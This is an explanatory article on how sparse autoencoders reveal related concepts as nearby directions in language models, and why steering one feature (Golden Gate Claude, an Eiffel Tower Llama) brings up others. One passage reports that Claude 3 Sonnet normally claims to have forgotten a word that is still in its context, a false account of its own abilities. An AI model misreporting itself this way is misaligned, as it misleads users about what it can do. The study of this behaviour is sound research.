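# Feature clustering in language models: why related concepts activate together and why steering one brings up others

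## How a concept becomes a direction, and what steering it does

Feature clustering is the tendency of language models to store related concepts close together. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and many recognisable concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. The directions for a bridge, its city and the city's other landmarks tend to point roughly the same way. Researchers can steer a model by strengthening one such direction while it writes. The model then mentions the chosen concept and often some related ones. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

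Steering one concept may in many cases bring up related concepts because their directions are close. Other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, and telling them apart requires some technical tools.

### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector without replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum:

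hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k from 1 to l

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector and hₗ is the stream after layer l. Attention carries information from one token to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Both take the current total as input and add their output to it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band because an early component can pass information to a much later one when the directions it writes along match the directions the later one reads. If an experimenter adds a vector halfway through the layers, it becomes part of the same sum, and later layers read it together with everything else.

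The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. They distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent only some this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but each covers one concept in one model and guarantees little about other concepts or models.

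How well a probe works also depends on which concept the experimenter tests for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, a classifier that can only read along a direction, told black stones from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my" stones from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

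A model has far more concepts to represent than its residual stream has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that a model can fit them in by letting feature directions overlap, if each feature is rarely active. This overlap is called superposition. It causes interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a non-zero inner product between two feature directions, so that activity along one also registers along the other.

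### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Nothing in a raw activation vector marks which overlapping directions went into it. The usual tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how active each feature i is on an activation vector x:

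fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and cᵢ a learned offset. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so a negative offset works as a firing threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i contributes when it is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

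‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over many activations. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The other punishes total feature activity, and λ sets how heavily, so the cheapest solution explains each token with few features. Weighting by ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder vectors to escape the penalty. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest activations, a variant that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe alongside the original.

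Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which makes it a usable description but leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained.

An SAE's features are initially unlabeled. To label one, researchers typically show another language model texts on which the feature fires strongly and texts on which it does not, then ask what the first group has in common. The resulting label describes when the feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output.

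### Two ways to steer

In additive steering, the simpler method, the experimenter picks a strength a and adds the feature's decoder direction, scaled by a, to the stream, giving x′ = x + a dᵢ. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this form. The direction can come from an SAE, or it can be the difference between a model's average activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors built from such contrasts and stresses that they work on average but can fail, or even have the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

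Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value v instead. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves, replaced fᵢ(x) by v in the reconstruction, put the error back unchanged, and did this at every token position. Written out, everything cancels except the one feature:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

So clamping is additive steering with a strength that adjusts to what was already there. If the feature was silent, the two methods coincide.

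Templeton and colleagues measured clamps in multiples of the highest activation they had seen in their data, and usually had to exceed that maximum to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because they moved one feature alone, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active with it. If so, the larger value makes up for the missing features. On a benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, plain prompting and fine-tuning both controlled the model better than SAE steering did. SAE steering is still useful for studying feature clustering because the experimenter knows exactly which vector was added.

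### Close, active together, or moved by steering

Talk of features that "cluster" runs together three claims that need separate evidence. Closeness in direction is a fact about vectors, and researchers usually measure it by the cosine similarity of two decoder directions:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two features co-activate when they fire on the same token, or in the same passage, more often than expected by chance. Spillover occurs when steering one feature changes behaviour associated with another concept.

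Two features can have similar directions and still rarely activate together, as with Monday and Tuesday. The two words appear in almost the same sentences, take the same prepositions and call for similar continuations, which favors similar directions for them in a model. But features specific to each day would seldom fire on the same token, because a token that means Monday does not mean Tuesday. Both might well fire over a whole paragraph about someone's calendar, so any claim of co-activation has to state the span of text it covers. The theory of superposition gives a reason why features that exclude each other can have similar directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes the interference between two features that are active at once from the interference that arises when only one is active, and reports that the second kind does much less harm in small networks. Features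 that are never active together cause only that second kind.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) computed a steering direction in image models for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Most pairs of directions had low cosine similarity, with a mean of 0.23, but beetle and cockroach reached 0.91, and mouse and shrew 0.89. Even classes with similar directions never occur together in the labels, because each picture has exactly one class label.

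Features can also be active together without having similar directions. In a French recipe, a feature for French text and a feature for cooking would both be active on token after token, but their directions could still be perpendicular. Interference is one reason they might be, because two features that often fire together would constantly distort each other's readings if their directions overlapped.

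Neither co-activation nor similarity of direction determines what steering will do. A feature may respond faithfully to a concept without any later layer using it, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues raise about their own features. Two features can therefore fire together even when steering one doesn't change the other's behaviour. Two close directions can also have separate effects if the components that read them respond to the part in which they differ. Spillover can also occur between features that have perpendicular directions and never fire together in ordinary text, if the model reasons from one concept to the other.

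### What overlap alone predicts

The effect of overlap at the steered layer is simple enough to calculate. Let all directions have length one, and call the inner product x · dⱼ the reading along direction j. An experimenter adds strength a along direction i. The new reading is

(x + a dᵢ) · dⱼ = x · dⱼ + a (dᵢ · dⱼ) = x · dⱼ + a cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

because the inner product of two unit vectors is their cosine. The reading along j moves by a times the cosine, whatever the stream contained before. With a negative cosine it falls.

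Steering at a strength of 10 raises the reading of a related feature by 3 if its cosine with the steering direction is 0.3. The reading of an unrelated feature, whose direction is random in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, changes much less. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/4,096, and the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one behaves like a single coordinate. Its typical size is therefore 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, and the reading moves by about 0.16. Random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, which Lee and colleagues mention as a warning against inferring much from small cosines.

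Now suppose that both features start at zero and fire only when their reading exceeds 2. Steering raises the related feature to 3, so it fires, and the unrelated one to only 0.16, so it doesn't. The threshold has turned a graded difference in overlap into a difference between firing and not firing. An unrelated feature that the text had already brought to 1.9 would also fire, though, because steering would raise it to 2.06.

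In the same example, chance overlap becomes a problem only at high steering strengths. At strength 10, a silent feature needs a cosine of 0.2 to reach the threshold. That is nearly thirteen times the typical random value, and among randomly placed directions it would practically never occur, even in a dictionary of tens of millions of features. At strength 128, a typical random overlap contributes 2, which equals the threshold, and roughly one unrelated feature in six would switch on. Templeton and colleagues observed that clamping a feature at 100 times its maximum typically reduced the model to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Many small overlaps could be part of the reason, but we can't confirm this from the example because their strengths are in different units.

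The calculation so far has used one direction for each feature, but an SAE feature has two. The decoder direction dⱼ is what the feature adds to the SAE's output, and the encoder direction eⱼ determines whether the feature fires. Steering feature i with strength a therefore changes the input to feature j by a (eⱼ · dᵢ). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared the two directions feature by feature. In SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-9B, their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean of 0.57 in SAEs trained on text embeddings, and lower values for features with close neighbours. The likely explanation is that training makes the encoder of such a feature less sensitive to what the feature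 shares with its neighbours.

A feature's encoder needs to turn only slightly away from its own decoder to stop responding to a neighbouring feature's direction. If the decoder directions of two features have cosine 0.3, the encoder of one can be exactly perpendicular to the decoder of the other and still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 with its own decoder. The predicted rise of 3 then becomes 0. So closeness between decoders, the usual measure of a feature's neighbourhood, can overstate how much steering one feature activates another in the SAE. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) accordingly records the crowding of decoder directions and the match between encoder and decoder as separate quantities. The model's later layers read the stream through their own weights, not through the SAE, and may respond to an overlap that the SAE's encoder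 does not respond to.

### Four routes from one concept to another

Steering could bring up a related concept in at least four ways, and several can operate at once. These possibilities are inferred from how transformers and SAEs work.

1. The directions overlap at the steered layer. Adding one then adds some of the other, as in the calculation above. Spillover by this route should be present immediately, before any later layer has run, and should grow with the overlap between what the experimenter writes and what the model reads.

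2. Later layers infer associated ideas. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". A feature for the wish to be alone and a feature for sadness had the largest effects on the completion "sad". The model had evidently got from a statement to an emotion that the statement does not name. A model that can do this from text may do it from a steered vector too, and go from a bridge to its city even if the two directions are perpendicular. The city would then be missing from the stream at the steered layer and appear only higher up.

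3. The model reads back its own steered text. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once steering has made it write about a bridge, the words on the page call up the city, the bay and the fog as they would in any other document. This route cannot affect the first token the model writes, and it closes if the experimenter holds the text fixed and only measures how the predictions change.

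4. The feature was broader than its label. One of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even on wormholes. Had someone seen only its bridge examples and labelled it "bridges", tunnels in the steered output would look like spillover, although the feature was doing what it always does. Liu and Deng regard labels drawn from activating texts as often too broad or too simple, and either fault would blur the line between target and side effect. The evidence for this route lies in ordinary text, especially in the passages where the feature fires weakly.

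A correlation between cosine and spillover doesn't show which of these routes is responsible. Related concepts tend to have close directions, but a model also infers them from each other and writes about them together, and a labeller is most likely to lump them into a single feature. A sharper test would remove the overlap but keep the meaning. If the experimenter steers with dᵢ − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) dⱼ instead of dᵢ, the reading along dⱼ does not change. Any neighbour that still appears in the output must have come by another route, or through an overlap that dⱼ does not capture.

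## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, eleven weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues published the study that made this feature famous. The group had already extracted readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would still work on a model in public use. They labelled each feature with its dictionary and number, so the bridge feature, 34M/31164353, comes from the 34M dictionary, the largest of three. About 65 per cent of that dictionary's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

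To find features related to a subject, the team gave the model a short prompt and noted which features activated most strongly on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353. It was followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The team also tried a photograph of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. After they removed every feature that also activated on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature again ranked first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and then one for landmarks and nature trails.

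The bridge feature fires alongside related features on these two inputs. But two inputs, both about the bridge, aren't enough to show that these features generally activate together.

### Three neighbourhoods

Templeton and colleagues looked separately at which features have decoder directions close to that of the bridge feature. Features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio (the parkland at the southern end of the bridge), are close to it. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near San Francisco, are further away in direction. Features for tourist regions abroad, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

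Physical distance only partly explains the order. Solano County is much nearer to the bridge than Yosemite, yet both are in the middle group. The Médoc is a wine region on another continent, but people write about it in the same sort of travel guide. Similar contexts in the training text would explain that better than geography would. It is also striking that none of the named neighbours is another bridge, although these are only examples and the rest may include some.

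The map depends on the dictionary as well as on the model. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in this area, but the smallest does not. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes eleven narrower ones in the largest. Even in the largest, the team found features for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. So the model may still represent a concept that is missing from a neighbourhood.

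The neighbourhood of an immunology feature, 1M/533737, falls into distinct clusters. One covers people with weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause this. In one direction from that cluster, the features cover particular illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then the organs involved. In another direction, they cover microscopic components such as immunoglobulins, and techniques such as vaccination. A cluster well apart from all of these covers immunity outside medicine, for example in law. Legal immunity shares little with medical immunity beyond the word and a general notion of protection, but that was apparently enough to place it at the edge of the same neighbourhood.

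The team found no clean clusters around an inner-conflict feature, 1M/284095. Features for balancing trade-offs lie near features for opposing principles and legal conflict, while those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away. The grouping is less clear than it was for immunology. This may be more typical of abstract concepts, but three neighbourhoods that researchers chose because they were interesting can't establish what is typical.

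Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". This is a reasonable impression from reading the labels of nearby features, but they did not measure the correlation by having people rate how related the pairs were without knowing the distances.

### What makes the feature fire

The bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occur on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The language of the text makes little difference. When the model processed the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example shown.

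To test how specific the feature is, they drew roughly 1,000 of its activations from the SAE's training data and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare each text with the feature's description. It used a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token that fired.
- 2: it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text close by.
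- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that made the feature fire.

The strong activations all scored as highly consistent with the description, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The team checked some of the ratings by hand. They found the same pattern in three other features, but they had chosen all four for their straightforward meanings, so the result doesn't carry over to the average feature. The test also checks only whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. The Wikipedia sentences are the team's only check on whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present.

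Templeton and colleagues give five possible reasons why the bridge feature activates on passages about something else, and they don't choose between them. The strength of the activation might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is the subject. The feature might respond fully to the bridge and faintly to related things, such as other landmarks in San Francisco. The SAE might have failed to separate features that are distinct in the model. Interference between overlapping directions might prevent the model itself from activating the feature on exactly the right texts. Or the label might be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly at low activations.

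The choice between these explanations matters for feature clustering. If interference is the cause, the feature fires weakly on Alcatraz because two directions lie close together. But if the feature represents the bridge most strongly and related places such as Alcatraz more weakly, then a steered model that mentions Alcatraz is not showing spillover.

"Golden Gate Bridge" may not be the right name for 34M/31164353. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and the team's published scores suggest that the typical text on which the feature is active at all has nothing to do with the bridge. If so, a name taken from the strongest examples describes only a small minority of the feature's activity. The way researchers usually look at features makes this easy to miss. The team's published pages show the top examples, followed by samples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength,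 so a band with very few texts gets as much room as one with many. Steering at several times the maximum activation does not correct this impression, because it tests only what the feature does at the top of its range and beyond.

Templeton and colleagues reply that very weak activations probably mean little. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They add that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most, so those are the ones whose specificity matters.

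Within a single feature, stronger activation almost necessarily means a larger effect, because the feature's contribution to the stream grows with its activation. This relationship is much weaker between features, as the team's own results show. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set one feature at a time to zero to measure how much the answer "Sacramento" depended on it. Features for California and for the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was about 0.12. These rankings compare features with one another, not with their own maximum activations, so they don't refute the reply. They do suggest that a faint activation shouldn't be dismissed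 without testing its effect.

### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at 10 times the highest activation they had seen. The model normally says it has no physical form when asked, but with the clamp on it identified itself as the bridge. A user in the chat thread *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude* quotes part of the reply as "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". The feature's label, which came from reading texts, correctly predicted its effect even in these conversations, where the feature was inactive before the clamp.

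Later that week, Anthropic opened a steered version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, to the public for 24 hours. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model a hidden instruction to play a bridge or trained it further.

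The conversations that users saved are the best record of what else came up. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it said suited the pelican's orange colour and suspension cables. When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the ingredients began with a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and included a gallon of seawater. The instructions told the cook to let the fog roll in and later to cross the bridge by balloon or helicopter. The blog AI Weirdness reprints a screenshot in which a user asks for a pancake recipe that doesn't mention bridges. The model agrees, but praises the view of the bay from the Golden Gate Bridge before starting the recipe. The screenshot comes from social media, so it is hard to verify.

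riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, posted a longer conversation. It opens with a greeting from the model that describes the bridge, the San Francisco Bay and the fog. The user then set the model a game in which it must mention neither the city nor the bridge for ten replies. Asked how it was doing, it wrote about the morning's fog and the sea wind in the bay area. Asked where it was, it offered a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. On a further attempt it described a Pacific coast with cargo ships and rocky cliffs, and then the bridge itself.

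In these conversations, the model often mentions the city, the bay and the fog, but never Alcatraz, the Presidio, Lake Tahoe or Yosemite. It mostly mentions the bridge's own parts and surroundings (paint, cables, toll, weather, water), which belong in almost any description of the bridge. It doesn't introduce local foods such as sourdough either. Users brought up the pretzels and pancakes, and the model added seawater and bricks to the pretzels.

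If overlap between directions drives the steered text, it is somewhat surprising that the model writes about fog and not Alcatraz. Suppose, for illustration, that the Alcatraz feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the bridge feature and the same maximum activation in ordinary text. Clamping the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum would then raise the reading along Alcatraz's direction by three times that feature's own maximum, far more than a passage about the prison would produce. One explanation is that a close neighbour's encoder and the later layers may respond little to the part that the two directions share. Another is that the model can write only one token at a time, and the bridge feature at ten times its maximum would usually influence that token more than the Alcatraz feature at three times its own. A handful of conversations can't decide between these explanations, and there may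 have been one about Alcatraz that nobody saved.

The transcripts are therefore anecdotal evidence of spillover. Users shared them because they were funny, and had named the city or a bridge in several of their questions. There are no answers from the unsteered model to the same questions for comparison. Once the model has written "Golden Gate Bridge", it would probably mention San Francisco even with the clamp off.

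The neighbourhood map doesn't fill this gap, because it compares decoder directions, which steering doesn't change. Templeton and colleagues don't report how active the neighbouring features became under the clamp. Researchers could test the link by counting how often the model mentions Alcatraz with and without the clamp, on questions unrelated to California, and comparing the increase with that for an equally famous place whose direction is far from the bridge's. The case shows that related features have similar directions and that steering this one changes what the model writes, but not that the similarity explains which other concepts appear.

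Steering the inner-conflict feature made the model answer truthfully, which would have been hard to predict from the features near it. The team asked the model to forget a word. It can't do this while the word is still in the conversation, but it normally claims that it has. When the team clamped the inner-conflict feature at twice its maximum activation just before the last answer, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Among the features near inner conflict, the team mention trade-offs, legal conflict and guilt, but not honesty. An honesty feature might still be nearby, but it seems at least as likely that a model steered towards a dilemma goes on, in its later layers, to represent the conflict between the request and the truth.

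### An Eiffel Tower in an open model

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on the same model. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried a similar experiment on a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He searched Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of 32. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77. He steered the model first by adding the feature's decoder direction and later by clamping the feature.

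Only a very narrow range of strengths worked. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, however, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11, and 8 had no obvious effect. Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic had used 5 to 10 times the maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 here.

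Louapre doesn't know why Claude could be steered at much higher multiples of a feature's maximum activation. Part of the answer may be that these multiples are a poor unit for comparing models. The effect on the rest of the network depends on the length of the added vector relative to the activations it is added to. In Llama, the behaviour changed when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

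For a more systematic test, he had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it brought in the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. He combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. After choosing the best steering strength on a smaller set, he ran 400 prompts. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with a combined score of 0.44. An unsteered model simply told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer had a combined score of 1.67. Clamping the feature brought in the tower more often than adding the direction did, without lowering the other grades. Penalizing repeated words and making sampling less random then improved fluency.

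So the effect is not peculiar to Claude, but it is fragile in the smaller model. Steering may also have brought up related concepts. At strength 8, the business ideas never mentioned the tower, but they seemed to Louapre vaguely inspired by French food and culture. If that is right, a related concept appeared at a lower steering strength than the target did. Simple overlap can still explain this. The push towards France would be weaker than the push towards the tower, but a café or a bakery is already a natural answer to the question, so it needs a much smaller push than a wrought-iron tower does. However, this was one prompt, and an unsteered model might have suggested a bakery too.

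AI Weirdness tried the finished model and noticed that it favoured towers in general, along with elevators, views, climbing and celebrations. Its ideas for April Fools' pranks included a tower of pancakes hung from the ceiling and a fake space station in an elevator. When asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, it compared the height of the bridge's towers with that of the Eiffel Tower. As with Golden Gate Claude, most of these themes relate to visiting the monument itself. The published examples mention no other Paris sights, but one suggests building a model of the Eiffel Tower or the London Eye.

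Louapre's grades measured only references to the tower, so they don't show how common such associations were. The grading model sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure, so some of the answers most relevant to spillover may have been graded as failures.

He also tried steering several features together. He had found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers, and he steered with two of them and then with eight. The combined score rose only slightly. He thinks the features may be redundant copies of one concept, though he also allows that his search may have missed the best combination of strengths. The experiment doesn't test the suspicion of Templeton and colleagues that a single feature needs an unnaturally high clamp because the features that usually activate with it are inactive. In choosing the 19, he had discarded every feature that seemed to be about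 Paris, towers or famous landmarks more generally, and those are the features that would also be active in ordinary text about the Eiffel Tower. A direct test would steer the tower feature together with some of the discarded ones and see whether lower strengths were then enough.

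## A map of which features fire together

To steer the Eiffel Tower feature along with the features that usually fire with it, an experimenter would first need to identify those features. This requires counting how often features fire together over a large amount of text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this for a whole SAE and compared the result with the directions of its decoder vectors.

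The team used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. The SAE has about 16,000 features, reads the residual stream at layer 12, and has an average of 41 features active per token. The text came from The Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and chat logs. The team took at most 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents and cut them into blocks of 256, which gave up to 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as firing if its activation exceeded 1. Two features counted as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block, even 200 tokens apart.

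### Scoring a pair of features

A raw count of shared blocks is misleading, because two very common features will share many blocks by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that feature i fires in 50 of 1,000 blocks, feature j in 40, and both in 20:

| | j fires | j is silent |
|---|---|---|
| i fires | a = 20 | b = 30 |
| i is silent | c = 20 | d = 930 |

If the two features were unrelated, they would share about 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 blocks, so 20 is about ten times the number expected by chance. Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning such a table into a single score. The scores below are for this pair and two others. The features in the "never together" pair fire as often as these two but share no blocks (a = 0, b = 50, c = 40, d = 910). In the "unrelated" pair, one feature fires in 900 blocks and the other in 40, and they share 36, the number expected by chance (a = 36, b = 864, c =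 4, d = 96).

| Measure | Formula | Pair above | Never together | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | a / (a + b + c) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Dice coefficient | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Overlap coefficient | a / (the smaller of a + b and a + c) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0 |

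For the first pair, phi is (20 × 930 − 30 × 20) / √(50 × 950 × 40 × 960), or 18,000 / 42,708.

Simple matching gives 0.91 to two features that never fire together, because it counts shared inactivity as agreement and most features are inactive most of the time. The overlap coefficient gives 0.90 to the unrelated pair, because a feature that fires almost everywhere will usually be firing when another feature does. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data, and it is the only one of the five measures that is always zero for independent features.

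Phi has a weakness too, because it can understate the link between a broad concept and a narrow one inside it. Suppose a general feature for place names fires in 400 blocks, and a bridge feature fires in 10 of those and nowhere else. Phi is only 0.12, because the general feature usually fires without the bridge feature.

### Lobes for code, conversation and science

Li and colleagues then grouped the features by spectral clustering. This method treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network into a chosen number of groups, so that strong links mostly stay inside a group. This step does not use the decoder directions. The team called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of a brain.

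When the features are divided into two lobes, one fires mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe splits roughly into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The team named the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model and noting which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text. All five measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics, so at least that lobe does not depend on which of them is used.

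To find out whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions, the team ran two tests:

- They clustered the features a second time, using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Their score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, using 80 per cent of the features for training and the rest for testing.

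Phi gave the best match between lobes and directions in both tests. For a baseline, the team shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters in the first test and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines.

Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,000 features and a handful of groups, agreement scores for shuffled labels have a standard deviation of only about 0.0001. An agreement of 0.1, which most people would call weak, would be about a thousand standard deviations from the shuffled average.

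The result also concerns very large groups, and Li and colleagues limit the claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale". In a three-way split, an average lobe holds more than 5,000 features, which form some 14 million pairs. A feature for brackets in formulas and a feature for import statements in Python could both belong to the code and mathematics lobe but rarely fire in the same document. The neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably fall in one English lobe, along with features for cookery and football. Lobes therefore can't explain why steering that feature brought up fog and not football.

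The team's comparison of individual features with their neighbours is more useful here. For each feature, they took the neighbours with the highest cosine similarity and computed phi for each pair. Closer neighbours tended to have higher phi in both layers they examined, though the trend was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Many features in layer 0 stand for single words, and a feature for a word is less likely than one for a topic to fire in the same passage as its neighbours. The trend is a tendency across thousands of pairs, so many close pairs may still seldom fire together.

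### Parallelograms and a flattened cloud

Li and colleagues also looked for structure at smaller and larger scales. The small structures, which they call crystals, are sets of four concepts whose directions form a parallelogram or trapezoid. In an ideal case, the step from Austria to Vienna would point the same way as the step from Switzerland to Bern, and that shared step would represent "capital of". The team subtracted features from one another to look for recurring differences, but found mostly noise.

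They traced the problem by examining the model's own activations, instead of SAE features, on pairs of words with a known relation. Much of the difference between two words' activations reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The shapes became far more regular after the team removed the effects of word length and similar distractions with a statistical method called linear discriminant analysis. But the method requires knowing in advance which pairs share a relation, so the result doesn't show that one could discover crystals in an SAE without that knowledge. It does suggest that closeness in direction reflects trivial properties such as word length as well as meaning.

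At the largest scale, the team found that the feature directions don't spread out evenly. Some dimensions carry much more of the variation than others, with the share per dimension falling off roughly as a power law. The fall is steepest in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Directions that crowd into some dimensions overlap more, on average, than evenly spread ones, so the earlier estimate of chance overlap, which assumed random directions, is too low for real features. Li and colleagues leave open why the directions take this shape or form lobes at all. Training an autoencoder on correlated words offers one explanation.

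### Features that share a token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom defined co-activation much more strictly, requiring both features to fire on the same token. They also studied Gemma-2-2b, along with GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model for which they had SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features.

They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and drew a network with a link between every two features that ever fired together. Weak links connected nearly all the features, so they raised the minimum link strength until no connected group had more than 200 features. Features left with no links counted as isolated, and the rest formed clusters. To see what a cluster represented, they collected text that activated it and plotted its features' activations along the few dimensions in which those activations varied most.

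Only a small fraction of features belonged to a cluster. In larger SAEs, the clusters were smaller and held a smaller share of the features, though that share eventually levelled off. The share depends partly on the cut-off, because a more lenient limit than 200 would have left more features connected. The comparison between SAE sizes is more informative, since the team applied the same rule to each.

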